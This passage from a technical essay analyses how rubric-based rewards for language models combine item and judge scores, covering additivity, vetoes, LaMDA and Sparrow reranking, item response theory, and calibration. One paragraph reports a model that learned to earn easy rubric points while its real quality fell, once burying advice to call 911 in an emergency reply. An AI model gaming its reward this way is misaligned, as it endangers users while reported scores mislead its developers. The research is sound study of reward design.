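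For two rubric items, the proof takes one comparison. Let $u(y_1, y_2)$ be the value of a pair of scores, and fix a reference score for each item, $r_1$ and $r_2$. One gamble gives $(y_1, y_2)$ or $(r_1, r_2)$ with equal probability. Another gives $(y_1, r_2)$ or $(r_1, y_2)$ with equal probability. Both have the same marginals, because item 1 comes out as $y_1$ or $r_1$ half the time each, and item 2 as $y_2$ or $r_2$. If only marginals matter, the two gambles have the same expected value, so

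$$u(y_1, y_2) = u(y_1, r_2) + \big[u(r_1, y_2) - u(r_1, r_2)\big].$$

The first term depends only on $y_1$ and the bracket only on $y_2$, so $u$ is a sum.

Bacchus and Grove show how the condition can fail, using the example of a person who cares about health and wealth. Having both is worth 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the person gets both or neither with equal probability, it is 2.5. Both gambles give a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, but the person prefers the second because having both is worth more than the sum of their separate values, which is 3.

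This person prefers being healthy whether rich or poor, and prefers being rich whether healthy or sick, but that isn't enough to justify a sum. Likewise, a designer may believe that accuracy and conciseness are always good and still need a non-additive reward, for instance because a short reply is worth little if it is wrong. A reward with a term for that pair of items would need the joint distribution of the two scores, although the other items could still enter separately. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes the general case, in which terms can depend on groups of attributes and expected utility depends on the marginals over those groups.

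Fishburn remarked that many procedures for rating people and products rely on additivity without making the assumption explicit. Many rubric rewards do the same. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), an LLM that can read images gives a response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, for no, partial or full credit, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. Half meeting two equally weighted criteria therefore adds as much to the reward as fully meeting one and missing the other, though some users would surely not value the two outcomes equally.

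*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how much a sum loses in practice. Ten LLM raters, each using a different criterion such as truthfulness or conciseness, scored the answers in 2,000 examples from a public dataset. The researchers then tried to predict an overall preference score from the ten ratings. The preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a CEO. The table gives the share of the variance in these scores that each method explained.

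| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of the ten ratings | 0.498 |
| Linear regression on the mean | 0.544 |
| Sum of ten learned curves, one per criterion | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The sum of learned curves has the form $\sum_i f_i(y_i)$. The neural network could also learn how criteria interact, but it explained only 0.003 more. When the target was the average score of all 14 characters, the sum was slightly ahead, by 0.695 to 0.690. Assuming additivity therefore made the fit almost no worse here, though real people may combine criteria in less regular ways than a model playing a character. Choosing good curves and weights improved the fit more, but part of the gain over the plain mean would not improve selection, because linear regression on the mean only stretches and shifts the scale, which leaves the ranking of replies unchanged.

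### Whose scores count

The functions $f_{i,a}$ also determine how much each judge matters. A simple choice is

$$f_{i,a}(y) = w_a\, v_i\, g_i(y),$$

where $w_a$ is the weight of the judge, $v_i$ the weight of the item, and $g_i$ the value of each score on that item. Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging over a fixed set of trusted judges, who might have had more training or time than the others. A "judge" in this set could also be a group that discusses a text and agrees on a score. Judges outside the set have a weight of zero in the reward, but their past scores still help to train the judge model. Equal weights within the set make sense only if the system should try to please all its members equally.

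The reward can instead be the predicted score of the user in the conversation. Hashemi and colleagues propose treating a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click as one more human score to predict, so that ordinary users can serve as judges. For a user who has never clicked, the network would use the weights it has learned for everyone.

The choice of judge can change which reply is selected. Suppose two judges are both predicted to give the first candidate an average score of 3.0, while the second candidate has predicted averages of 4.0 from the first judge and 2.4 from the second. Averaged over both judges, the second candidate scores higher, at 3.2 to 3.0. But if the second judge is the user, the system should send the first candidate, because the user is predicted to score it higher.

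Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. A judge whose predicted scores for the candidates range from 1.5 to 3.8 will affect the ranking far more than one whose predictions all lie between 2.9 and 3.1. This is appropriate if the second judge sees little difference between the replies, but not if that judge just avoids the ends of the scale. In that case, since $f_{i,a}$ can differ between judges, a designer could stretch the second judge's scores to compensate. A judge who scores every reply higher by the same amount needs no correction, because the ranking stays the same.

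Adding predicted judges also provides less new evidence than adding real ones. Hashemi and colleagues expect the errors for different judges of the same text to be positively correlated, because all the predictions come from the same LLM answers. If the LLM misreads a reply, averaging over 24 predicted judges will not cancel the mistake.

A system that combines several LLM raters also needs weights, but these should favour whichever rater is likely to be accurate, so a developer can learn them from data. Liu and colleagues combine the raters' score distributions with weights that vary from text to text. Across ten test settings, this improved the rank correlation with human scores by an average of 0.079 over a method that weights every rater equally. A developer cannot set the weights on judges by testing accuracy, because those weights reflect a choice about whom the system should serve.

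Some ways of combining judges' scores are not sums. A designer who wants no one to be badly served might use the lowest score that any judge gives. For legal review, Hashemi and colleagues suggest using the maximum, because lawyers may want to see any document that at least one of them would consider relevant. Their version takes the highest of the judges' predicted mean scores, which requires only each judge's marginal distribution. This differs from the expected value of the highest score, which depends on how the judges' scores vary together.

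Averages over judges can also hide disagreement. A 2 from one judge and a 4 from another have the same mean as two 3s. Hashemi and colleagues raise this objection and suggest looking at the judges' separate scores alongside the mean. A suitable $f$ helps to some extent. If $f$ maps the scores 1 to 4 to −3, 2, 3 and 4, a 2 and a 4 still average 3, but a 1 and a 4 average only 0.5, compared with 2.5 for a 2 and a 3.

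Yet no choice of $f$ can penalize disagreement itself. Suppose each of two judges is equally likely to give a 2 or a 4. They might always agree or always disagree. Each judge's marginal distribution is the same in both cases, so every additive reward has the same expected value. To distinguish the two cases, the reward has to depend on the judges' scores jointly.

### The weights in LaMDA

LaMDA, the Google dialogue model from the first section, is an early example of a dialogue system that scores replies with a weighted sum. The weights are 3, 1 and 1 for how sensible, specific and interesting a reply is. Thoppilan and colleagues note that because LaMDA rates its own candidates, each rating requires only a few more tokens once it has processed a reply.

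LaMDA's labels are dependent scores. If a crowdworker didn't mark a reply as sensible, it counted as neither specific nor interesting, and a reply that wasn't specific couldn't be interesting. This left only four possible combinations of labels, worth 0, 3, 4 and 5 points. Suppose their probabilities for some reply are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The expected reward is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 = 3.7$. The separate probabilities are 0.9 for sensible, 0.7 for specific and 0.3 for interesting, so the ranking formula also gives $3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 3.7$.

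The weights determine how much risk the system takes. A bland reply that is certain to be sensible, but not specific, earns 3 points. A bolder reply that earns all three labels with probability $p$, and otherwise none, has an expected reward of $5p$, so LaMDA would prefer it only if $p$ were above 0.6. With equal weights, the threshold would be one third. Some reward for specificity is necessary because sensibleness alone is easy to achieve. Thoppilan and colleagues cite a trivial program that scores 70% on sensibleness by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok".

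Thoppilan and colleagues say they used the weight of 3 because it worked well for all their metrics. They measured overall quality as the plain average of the three labels, so they weighted the labels differently when choosing replies than when grading them.

Each label was a majority vote, so a reply that three of the five crowdworkers found interesting received the same label as one that all five found interesting. Adding up the individual judgments would have kept that difference. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the crowdworkers disagreed, and that combining many safety objectives into a single score left little room to weight them differently.

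A separate safety filter, outside the sum, had an advantage over learning safety's weight from people's preferences. In Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, harmlessness was among the criteria that contributed least to predicting the preference scores. Their measure of importance reflects statistical significance rather than effect size, and most of the answers may have been harmless. Even so, a reward fitted to such data could give harmlessness almost no weight, and a pleasing but harmful reply could then be selected.

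Google opened LaMDA to the public in 2022 through limited demos in an app called AI Test Kitchen, and said the demos "aren't finished products" (Google, 2022). Thoppilan and colleagues had described their system as a recipe for later production versions, so the demos may have ranked replies differently from that system.

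## Rewards that do not add up

Some rewards can't be written as a sum over rubric items. A designer may want an unsafe reply to score zero, whatever its other scores. The reward could also be a product of scores, the lowest item score, or a fixed bonus for any reply whose total reaches a pass mark. The expected value of each of these rewards depends on how the item scores vary together, which separate predictions for each item don't capture.

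Suppose a rubric has two pass-or-fail items, completeness and conciseness, and the judge model gives candidates D and E a 0.5 chance of passing each item. D rests on a guess about what the user meant, and it passes both items if the guess is right and fails both if it is wrong. E is of medium length, and the judge will find it either complete but too long or concise but incomplete, so it passes exactly one item.

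| Reward | True expected value for D | True expected value for E | Value for either if the items were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items passed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point for passing both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 point for passing at least one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The middle row covers several rewards. When each item scores 0 or 1, the product of the scores, the lowest score and a reward for reaching a pass mark of two all equal 1 only when both items pass. The same is true of a conciseness point that only a complete reply can earn. Lowering the pass mark to one reverses the ranking of D and E. The two 0.5s are the same for both candidates, so no calculation that uses only the two 0.5s can produce either ranking.

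For a product of two scores, the missing quantity is their covariance:

$$E[y_1 y_2] = E[y_1]\,E[y_2] + \text{Cov}(y_1, y_2).$$

The covariance is 0.25 for D and −0.25 for E, so the value rises from 0.25 under independence to 0.5 for D and falls to 0 for E. On a scale from 1 to 4, the expected score on the worst item is 1 plus the probability that all scores are at least 2, the probability that all are at least 3, and the probability that all are 4. These are again joint probabilities.

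A veto needs less information than the other rewards. If $v$ is 1 when the reply passes the veto item and 0 otherwise, and the remaining pass-or-fail items have weights $w_j$, then

$$E\Big[v \sum_j w_j y_j\Big] = \sum_j w_j\, P(v = 1 \text{ and } y_j = 1).$$

The judge model has to predict the veto item jointly with each of the other items, but it doesn't have to predict how the others vary together.

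### Vetoes and gates in recent rubrics

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on rewards computed from an LLM rater's verdicts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that the weighted sum is still the default reward and that nonlinear alternatives are common. But those it describes transform each score before adding, so the reward is still additive, with a different choice of $f$.

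Adding up rubric scores can conflict with the rubric's own wording. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) prompts a model to write rubrics and to label a fact or safety check "Essential" if omitting it "invalidates the response". When the rubric is scored as a weighted sum, a response that misses an essential item can make up the lost points on other items.

Several papers enforce the stricter meaning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by a gate that is 0 if any essential item scores below 0.5 out of 1, or if two or more essential items earn only partial credit. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, committing a listed error cancels the credit for the answer and for every positive item. In *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, breaking a non-negotiable item gives its group a penalty score but leaves the other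 groups' scores unchanged.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on an additive medical reward raised its score on the kind of rubric used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on physician-written items held out of training from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to earn easy points, and in one emergency its reply didn't advise calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters in.

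The paper then grouped the same items without rewording them, and counted a group only if all its items held. This raised the physician-item score to 34.9. The full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids it, reached 36.8. But partial credit for each group gave 36.3, and a single rating of the whole checklist gave 36.7, so the all-or-nothing rule did not explain the gain. All these versions scored far below the untrained model's 54.1.

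*AdvancedIF* (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and found more support for strictness. Training with a reward given only for satisfying every item led to a score of 58.1, against 53.6 with a reward equal to the share of items satisfied. The test also counted a response as a success only if it satisfied every item, which favoured the strict reward. Even so, the fractional reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns of a dialogue, by 64.4 to 56.4. The paper reports 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8, which would put it last.

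Hard gates can also do worse than a sum. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, compared ways of handling items that make sense only if another item holds, such as credit for using evidence when the facts are wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B, hard gates averaged 64.0 on three benchmarks and a plain sum 66.4. A softer rule averaged 72.6. For an item with one prerequisite, it replaces the LLM rater's probability $p$ with

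$$p\,\big(q + (1-q)\lambda\big),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the prerequisite holds and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. With $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.4$ and the paper's $\lambda$ of 0.2 for a strong prerequisite, the item counts as 0.47. A hard gate, with $\lambda = 0$, would give 0.36. Lv and colleagues then add up the adjusted probabilities, since the dependence is already inside them. The formula treats $p$ as the chance of passing when the prerequisite holds, which may differ from what a rater returns when asked about the item alone.

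In most of these systems, the LLM rater's verdicts are already available, so the gated reward can be computed without predicting how the verdicts vary together. A system that selects replies by expected human score has only predictions, so it needs the probability that a judge would give each combination of scores.

### Why independence is doubtful

Hashemi and colleagues assume that a judge's answers are independent given the text, so LLM-Rubric's network gives the probability of a set of answers as the product of their separate probabilities. For D and E the product is 0.25, which is wrong for both.

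The assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the network receives only the LLM rater's answers about the text, not the text itself. If those answers don't show whether D's guess about the user is right, a judge whose scores are fully determined by the text will pass D on both items or on neither, and the network's input doesn't show which. The two scores are then fully dependent given that input, even though they are independent given the text.

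The LLM-Rubric experiments suggest that this dependence is large. Giving the network a judge's own answers to the other eight items doubled its correlation with that judge's satisfaction scores. If the judge's answers had been independent of one another given the LLM rater's answers, the extra answers should have raised the correlation almost not at all.

Human raters also tend to let a general impression influence their score on every item, which is called the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it as the correlation between one rater's scores on different criteria after allowing for the essay's quality and the rater's severity. On one set of English essays, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 for trained human raters, and the median for LLM raters was 0.19. On a second set, the human correlations were 0.53 and 0.59, and the LLM median was 0.37. These values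 depend heavily on the analysis. When Sunkavalli analysed the same human raters without the LLM raters, their correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26.

In the same study, asking an LLM rater about each criterion in a separate call reduced its median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for this reason, as LLM-Rubric does. Separate calls make the rater's answers more informative, but they don't remove the halo from the human scores that the system is trying to predict, so a faithful joint prediction would have to reproduce that halo.

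None of this affects the expected value of an additive reward. It does affect the error bars around the total. If $m$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their sum has variance

$$m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

With nine items and a correlation of 0.4, the variance is 4.2 times what it would be if the items were independent, so error bars that assume independence are about half as wide as they should be. Averages over predicted judges have the same problem, because the predictions share the LLM rater's errors. Hashemi and colleagues expect that modelling the judgments jointly would widen the uncertainty bands.

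When rewards are not additive, a wrong assumption about how items depend on each other can change which reply wins. Suppose a reply earns a point only if it passes all nine items. Candidate F has a 0.9 chance of passing each item. Candidate G is certain to pass eight and has a 0.5 chance of passing the ninth. Under independence, F's chance of passing all nine is $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, so the system sends G. But suppose F has a 0.8 chance of being sound. If it is sound, it passes every item, and if not, it passes each with probability 0.5. F's chance on each item is still 0.9, but its chance of passing all nine is now 0.80, which makes it much better than G. Assuming independence penalizes replies whose risks are spread over many items, even when those risks have a single cause.

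The nine separate probabilities limit F's chance of passing every item. That chance can't exceed 0.9, its chance of passing any one item, and can't fall below 0.1, because the nine chances of failing add up to 0.9. When two candidates' ranges don't overlap, the system can rank them without knowing how the item results depend on each other. Here G's 0.5 lies inside F's range, so the system can't rank F and G from the separate probabilities alone.

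### Sampling whole sets of scores

Singh and colleagues describe two ways to handle losses that depend on several unknown scores. Both use the Marformer's ability to predict any missing score from whichever others are present. One of them chains predictions together:

$$P(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1).$$

The system predicts the distribution of the first score and draws a value from it. It enters that value in the table as if a judge had given it, predicts the second score, draws again, and continues until the candidate has a full set of scores. It then computes the reward of that set, repeats the process many times and averages the results. Drawing a pass on completeness would raise the predicted chance of passing conciseness to 1 for D and lower it to 0 for E, so the average rewards would approach the correct values of 0.5 for D and 0 for E.

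A thousand sets of nine scores would take about 8,000 predictions for each candidate, though many of them can run in parallel. An estimated probability near one half would still have a standard error of 0.016, which is too large to distinguish closely matched candidates. However, the designer can change the reward without retraining the model or drawing new samples.

Chaining could also give different joint probabilities depending on which score is predicted first, such as conciseness or completeness, because nothing guarantees that the conditional distributions the Marformer learns are consistent with each other. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this possible inconsistency. They evaluate only individual predictions, and a model that predicts single scores well could still give inaccurate joint probabilities when its predictions are chained.

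### Predicting the composite reward directly

As an alternative to chaining, Singh and colleagues train the model to predict the loss itself as one more variable. For a rubric, a developer would add a column for the reward to the training data. If the reward is 1 when a judge gives at least a 3 on every item, the developer computes it from each judge's actual scores and trains the model to predict it alongside them. A candidate's expected reward is then the mean of a single marginal distribution, and any dependence between the items is already reflected in how often the reward equals 1.

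Predicting the reward directly requires one prediction instead of the thousands used in chaining, but the developer has to choose the reward before training. The prediction also has to be at least as accurate as the chained estimate, which may be hard when the outcome is rare. If only 2% of the training texts pass every item, the model has few passing examples to learn from.

A model cannot learn to predict a composite score directly if the training data lacks the scores needed to compute it. In the LLM-Rubric training set, only three of the 24 judges scored each conversation, so the lowest score across all 24 is unknown for every conversation. Chaining could still estimate it from predicted scores.

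A system can also ask an LLM rater for a composite verdict. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the rater reads the description of a group of items and returns one verdict for the group, so the system does not multiply separate verdicts on each item.

Like composite prediction, an overall-satisfaction question yields one score that reflects several qualities, and a system can maximize its expected value from a single marginal. But the designer writes the formula for a composite and computes it from answers the judges have already given, whereas each judge forms a satisfaction score by an unstated personal rule, which may include factors the rubric doesn't cover. LLM-Rubric's results are consistent with this, since even with a judge's real answers to the other eight items, the predictions could account for only about half the variance in satisfaction.

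Satisfaction is therefore useful for catching omissions in the rubric but unsuitable as a veto, because a judge may be satisfied with a reply that breaks a safety rule. Hashemi and colleagues advise against making user satisfaction the goal of development, and would also assess harm to the user, the system's owner and third parties.

### Sparrow's product of probabilities

Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind, ranked its candidates with a product. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained one model to score how much people would prefer a response and another to estimate whether it followed rules such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Sparrow wrote eight candidates for each turn, four of them based on web search results, and sent the one with the highest value of

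$$\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{\bar r}}\;\big(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n\big)^{1/n}.$$

Here $r$ is the candidate's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score on validation data, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the candidate follows the $i$-th of $n$ rules. Because of how the preference model was trained, the fraction can be read as the chance that a person would prefer this candidate to one with an average score. The other factor is the geometric mean of the $p_i$.

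Without the exponent $1/n$, the product of the rule probabilities would be the chance of following every rule, if violations of different rules were independent given the dialogue. Multiplying by the fraction would also assume that preference is independent of rule-following. Violations are unlikely to be independent, since a hostile reply may well break the rules against both threats and insults. When violations tend to occur together, the product understates the chance of following every rule. Glaese and colleagues don't present the formula as a joint probability. They call it "loosely inspired by" the product of experts, a method that multiplies the outputs of several models.

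The exponent doesn't change the ranking of candidates with equal preference scores, but it greatly weakens the rules relative to preference. Sparrow's training used 23 rules. If $n$ is 23 and a candidate has only a 10% chance of following one rule but is certain to follow the others, the geometric mean is $0.1^{1/23} = 0.90$, so a violation that is 90% likely lowers its score by only a tenth. The candidate would beat a fully compliant one with a preference factor of 0.5 if its own factor were above about 0.55. Under the plain product, it would need a factor above 5, which is impossible.

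Reranking made people prefer Sparrow's answers more often, whether the underlying model was only prompted, fine-tuned with supervision or trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning combined with reranking did best on preference and on resisting people who tried to make Sparrow break its rules. These comparisons don't show whether a product ranks candidates better than a sum would. During reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues instead put the preference score and the average rule score on a common scale and added them, along with rewards for valid and concise responses.

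### Rubric Response Theory

Rubric Response Theory (RRT) treats the scores on different items as evidence about one hidden quality. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use it to replace the points in rubric-based training in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They object that fixed points can give the same total to responses that passed different items. Points also reflect how much an item should count, not how well it distinguishes good responses from poor ones. And what one verdict adds to the sum never depends on the other verdicts.

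Item response theory comes from educational testing, where a correct answer to a hard question can reveal more about a strong student than a correct answer to an easy one. In RRT, a response of quality $z$ passes item $j$ with probability

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A neural network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the item, and training updates it as the language model improves. RRT starts from a normal distribution for $z$ centred on 0, combines it with the LLM rater's verdicts and takes the most probable quality as the reward.

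For example, suppose two items have discrimination 1 and difficulties 0 and 2, and the starting distribution has variance 1. The estimated qualities are as follows.

| Items passed | Points | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.52 |
| Easy item only | 1 | 0.43 |
| Hard item only | 1 | 0.62 |
| Both | 2 | 1.39 |

The middle two responses have the same number of points, but RRT gives a higher reward to the one that passed the hard item. Passing the easy item adds about 0.9 to the reward if the response failed the hard item and about 0.8 if it passed, so the reward is not additive. This depends on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve, which has a similar shape, RRT would rank responses by a weighted sum of the items they passed.

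RRT also assumes that verdicts on different items are independent, but only once the quality is fixed. The verdicts can still vary together because they share that quality, much as F's risks did. Yazdani and colleagues checked this assumption and found that the fitted quality explained between 72.8% and 85.3% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. The remaining dependence was concentrated among items with similar wording.

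The model cannot represent a candidate like E. It assumes that every item becomes easier to pass as quality rises, so a shared quality cannot make one item pass because another fails. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs. RRT's reward also ignores the points the rubric's author assigned, which matters if those points express a value judgement such as the priority of safety.

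Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Averaged over four datasets, the model satisfied 75.1% of rubric items when trained with RRT rewards and 73.4% when trained with points. The RRT-trained model also scored higher when graded in points, 75.5 to 73.8, although only the other model had been trained on them. On the medical and science datasets, RRT's gain over points was 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points in seven of eight difficulty bands, including all the hard ones.

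The advantage did not appear with two other models. RRT was 0.2 points behind with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points ahead with Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the 1.7-point gain could be due to chance.

RRT can also choose which items the LLM rater checks. After each verdict, it updates the estimated qualities and picks the item expected to reveal most about the responses being compared. Items that nearly every response would pass or fail reveal little. When the rater checked every item, a version of RRT whose item parameters stayed fixed during training scored 1.2 points above point-based training. With half the items checked, it came within 0.1 points of point-based training with all of them, so halving the checks removed roughly all of that gain. Point-based training scored 2.3 points lower when the rater checked a random half of the items.

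## What an unbiased expected reward requires

Hashemi and colleagues claim that the expected reward is unbiased, but this concerns only an average over many texts. A judge model can get that average right and still be no help in choosing between two replies, because choosing well requires more accurate predictions than being unbiased does.

### Four conditions on the predictions

For a fixed judge and rubric item, let $Y$ be the judge's score for a text drawn from a given population, and let $\hat p(k)$ be the probability that the judge model gives to score $k$ for that text. The table lists four conditions, from weakest to strongest. Each must hold for every score $k$.

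| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Correct overall frequencies | $E[\hat p(k)] = P(Y=k)$ |
| Calibration of each score | $P(Y=k \mid \hat p(k)=s) = s$ |
| Calibration of the whole distribution | $P(Y=k \mid \hat p = (s_1,\dots,s_4)) = s_k$ |
| True distribution | $\hat p(k) = P(Y=k \mid \text{text})$ |

If the judge gives a 4 to 30% of the texts, correct overall frequencies mean that the predicted probability of a 4 averages 0.3. Calibration of each score means that among texts with a predicted probability of 0.6 for a 4, 60% receive a 4. Calibration of the whole distribution means that among texts with the same four predicted probabilities, each score occurs as often as predicted. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls these two kinds of calibration "classwise" and "multiclass". Predicting the true distribution means that the probabilities are right for each individual text.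 Each condition in the table implies those above it, because predictions that are right within small groups of texts are also right on average over larger ones.

The weakest condition is enough for Hashemi and colleagues' claim. For any function $f$ that turns scores into reward, the average predicted reward minus the average actual reward is

$$E\Big[\sum_k \hat p(k) f(k)\Big] - E[f(Y)] = \sum_k f(k)\,\big(E[\hat p(k)] - P(Y=k)\big).$$

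If the overall frequencies are correct, every bracket is zero and so is the difference. The frequencies must also be correct for the difference to be zero for every $f$, because setting $f$ to 1 for one score and 0 for the others reduces the difference to that score's bracket.

For a reward with many judges and items, the difference is the sum of the differences for each judge-item pair. A designer may set $f_{i,a}$ to zero for every pair but one, so the expected reward is unbiased for all possible functions only if the frequencies are correct for each judge on each item. Correct frequencies for the judges as a group would be enough only if all judges had the same $f$.

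### Why a correct average is not enough for selection

Suppose the judge gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% of texts. A model that predicts these probabilities for every text satisfies every condition except predicting each text's true distribution. If the reward is the raw score, the model's expected reward is 2.9 for every reply, which is right on average but leaves all the candidates tied. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) also gives a constant prediction as an example of a predictor that can be calibrated but inaccurate.

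A model can predict the correct overall score frequencies and still rank replies in reverse. Suppose half of all replies have a 0.8 chance of satisfying the judge and half have a 0.2 chance, and the model swaps the two numbers. Its average prediction is still 0.5, which matches the true average, but the system sends the worse kind of reply whenever the candidates include both. Requiring each predicted score to be calibrated would rule this out, because only 20% of the replies with a prediction of 0.8 satisfy the judge.

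But calibrating each score separately can still leave expected rewards wrong. *Classifier Calibration* gives an example with four equally large groups of cases and three classes. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 in place of the classes, it looks like this:

| Predicted probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Actual shares | Predicted mean | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
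| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The predicted probabilities are calibrated for each score. For instance, the two groups with a predicted probability of 0.3 for a score of 1 have actual shares of 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. But every predicted mean is off by 0.1. If the reward is one point for any score above 1, the model predicts 0.7 for the top row and 0.6 for the row below it. The actual values are 0.6 and 0.7, so the system would choose the worse reply.

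Calibration of the whole distribution prevents this. Among texts with the same predicted distribution, the average reward then matches the prediction for every $f$. A reward that sums over several items needs a stronger form of calibration, in which each item's frequencies match its predicted distribution among texts that have the same predictions for all the items.

This kind of calibration is hard to check. Even if a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 286 possible distributions over four scores, but the LLM-Rubric training set has only 741 completed questionnaires. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) notes that researchers almost never use this kind of calibration because it is hard to compute.

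Even a perfectly calibrated model can predict the same distribution for texts with different true mean scores. In another example from *Classifier Calibration*, again with scores in place of classes, a model makes the same prediction for six texts. Two of them are equally likely to receive a 1 or a 2, and the other four a 2 or a 3. The calibrated prediction has a mean of 2.17, but the true means are 1.5 for the first two texts and 2.5 for the other four. LLM-Rubric's network has this limitation whenever the LLM rater gives the same answers for two replies.

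The average log-loss over the example's ten texts is 1.12. Perfect recalibration would lower this to 0.83, and knowing the true distributions would lower it further to 0.64. Only the second improvement, of 0.19, comes from telling apart texts that the model had treated alike.

### Why maximum likelihood favours calibration

Among texts that receive the same predicted distribution, the average log-loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies. Replacing miscalibrated predictions with those frequencies would therefore reduce the loss. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) separates out the part of the loss that comes from miscalibration to show that no predictor has a lower expected loss than the true distribution.

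For yes-or-no outcomes, Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs can reduce its expected loss. Training therefore leads to calibration if the model can represent such corrections and training finds them. They argue that large neural networks can probably represent them, because a few extra layers would be enough for a simple correction.

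Correct overall frequencies are easier to achieve. The output layer of LLM-Rubric's network has a constant term for every judge, item and score. When the likelihood is at its maximum, changing that constant slightly has no effect on it, which means that

$$\sum_t \big(\mathbf 1[y_t = k] - \hat p_t(k)\big) = 0,$$

where $t$ runs over the judge's training scores on that item and $\mathbf 1[y_t = k]$ is 1 if the score was $k$ and 0 otherwise. The average predicted probability then equals the frequency in the training data, even if the rest of the model is poor. In practice the match is approximate, since Hashemi and colleagues stop training early to avoid overfitting.

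A model that is too simple can be miscalibrated however much data it is trained on. Błasiok and colleagues demonstrate this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. In their example, the outcomes 0 and 1 are equally common. The input $x$ is spread evenly from −3 to 1 when the outcome is 0, and from −1 to 3 when it is 1. The true probability of a 1 is 0.5 between −1 and 1, and jumps to 1 above that range. The fitted curve cannot jump, so it gives about 0.81 just below $x = 1$, where the true probability is 0.5. The curve's average prediction is still correct. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss, so training moves away from it.

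Singh and colleagues explain that when no setting of the model matches the truth, maximum likelihood with enough data finds the setting with the smallest average divergence from the true distributions, where common kinds of input count for more in the average. The largest errors can therefore fall on judges or replies that are rare in the training data.

A flexible model trained on too little data can fit the training scores closely and be overconfident about new texts. Błasiok and colleagues give this as a reason why an earlier generation of image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets exactly, was poorly calibrated. On the LLM-Rubric conversations, Singh and colleagues found that every method was less well calibrated with 10 training conversations than with 175. With 10, the Marformer was less well calibrated than the Bayesian model, and two other neural methods were overconfident about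 the highest and lowest scores.

### Measured calibration errors

The usual way to measure calibration sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. The result can change abruptly when a prediction crosses from one bin to the next. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, avoid this by smoothing the observed frequencies over nearby predictions. The smoothed calibration error is the average distance between the predicted probability and the smoothed frequency. The method needs no tuning because it sets the smoothing width equal to the resulting error (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025).

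LLM-Rubric reports a smoothed calibration error below 0.05 for each of the four satisfaction scores, with all judges pooled. The predictions come from five-fold cross-validation on the simulated dialogues, so the network that made each prediction had not trained on that dialogue. Human judges provided the scores. The measurement doesn't cover the other eight rubric items or the conversations that people held with the systems.

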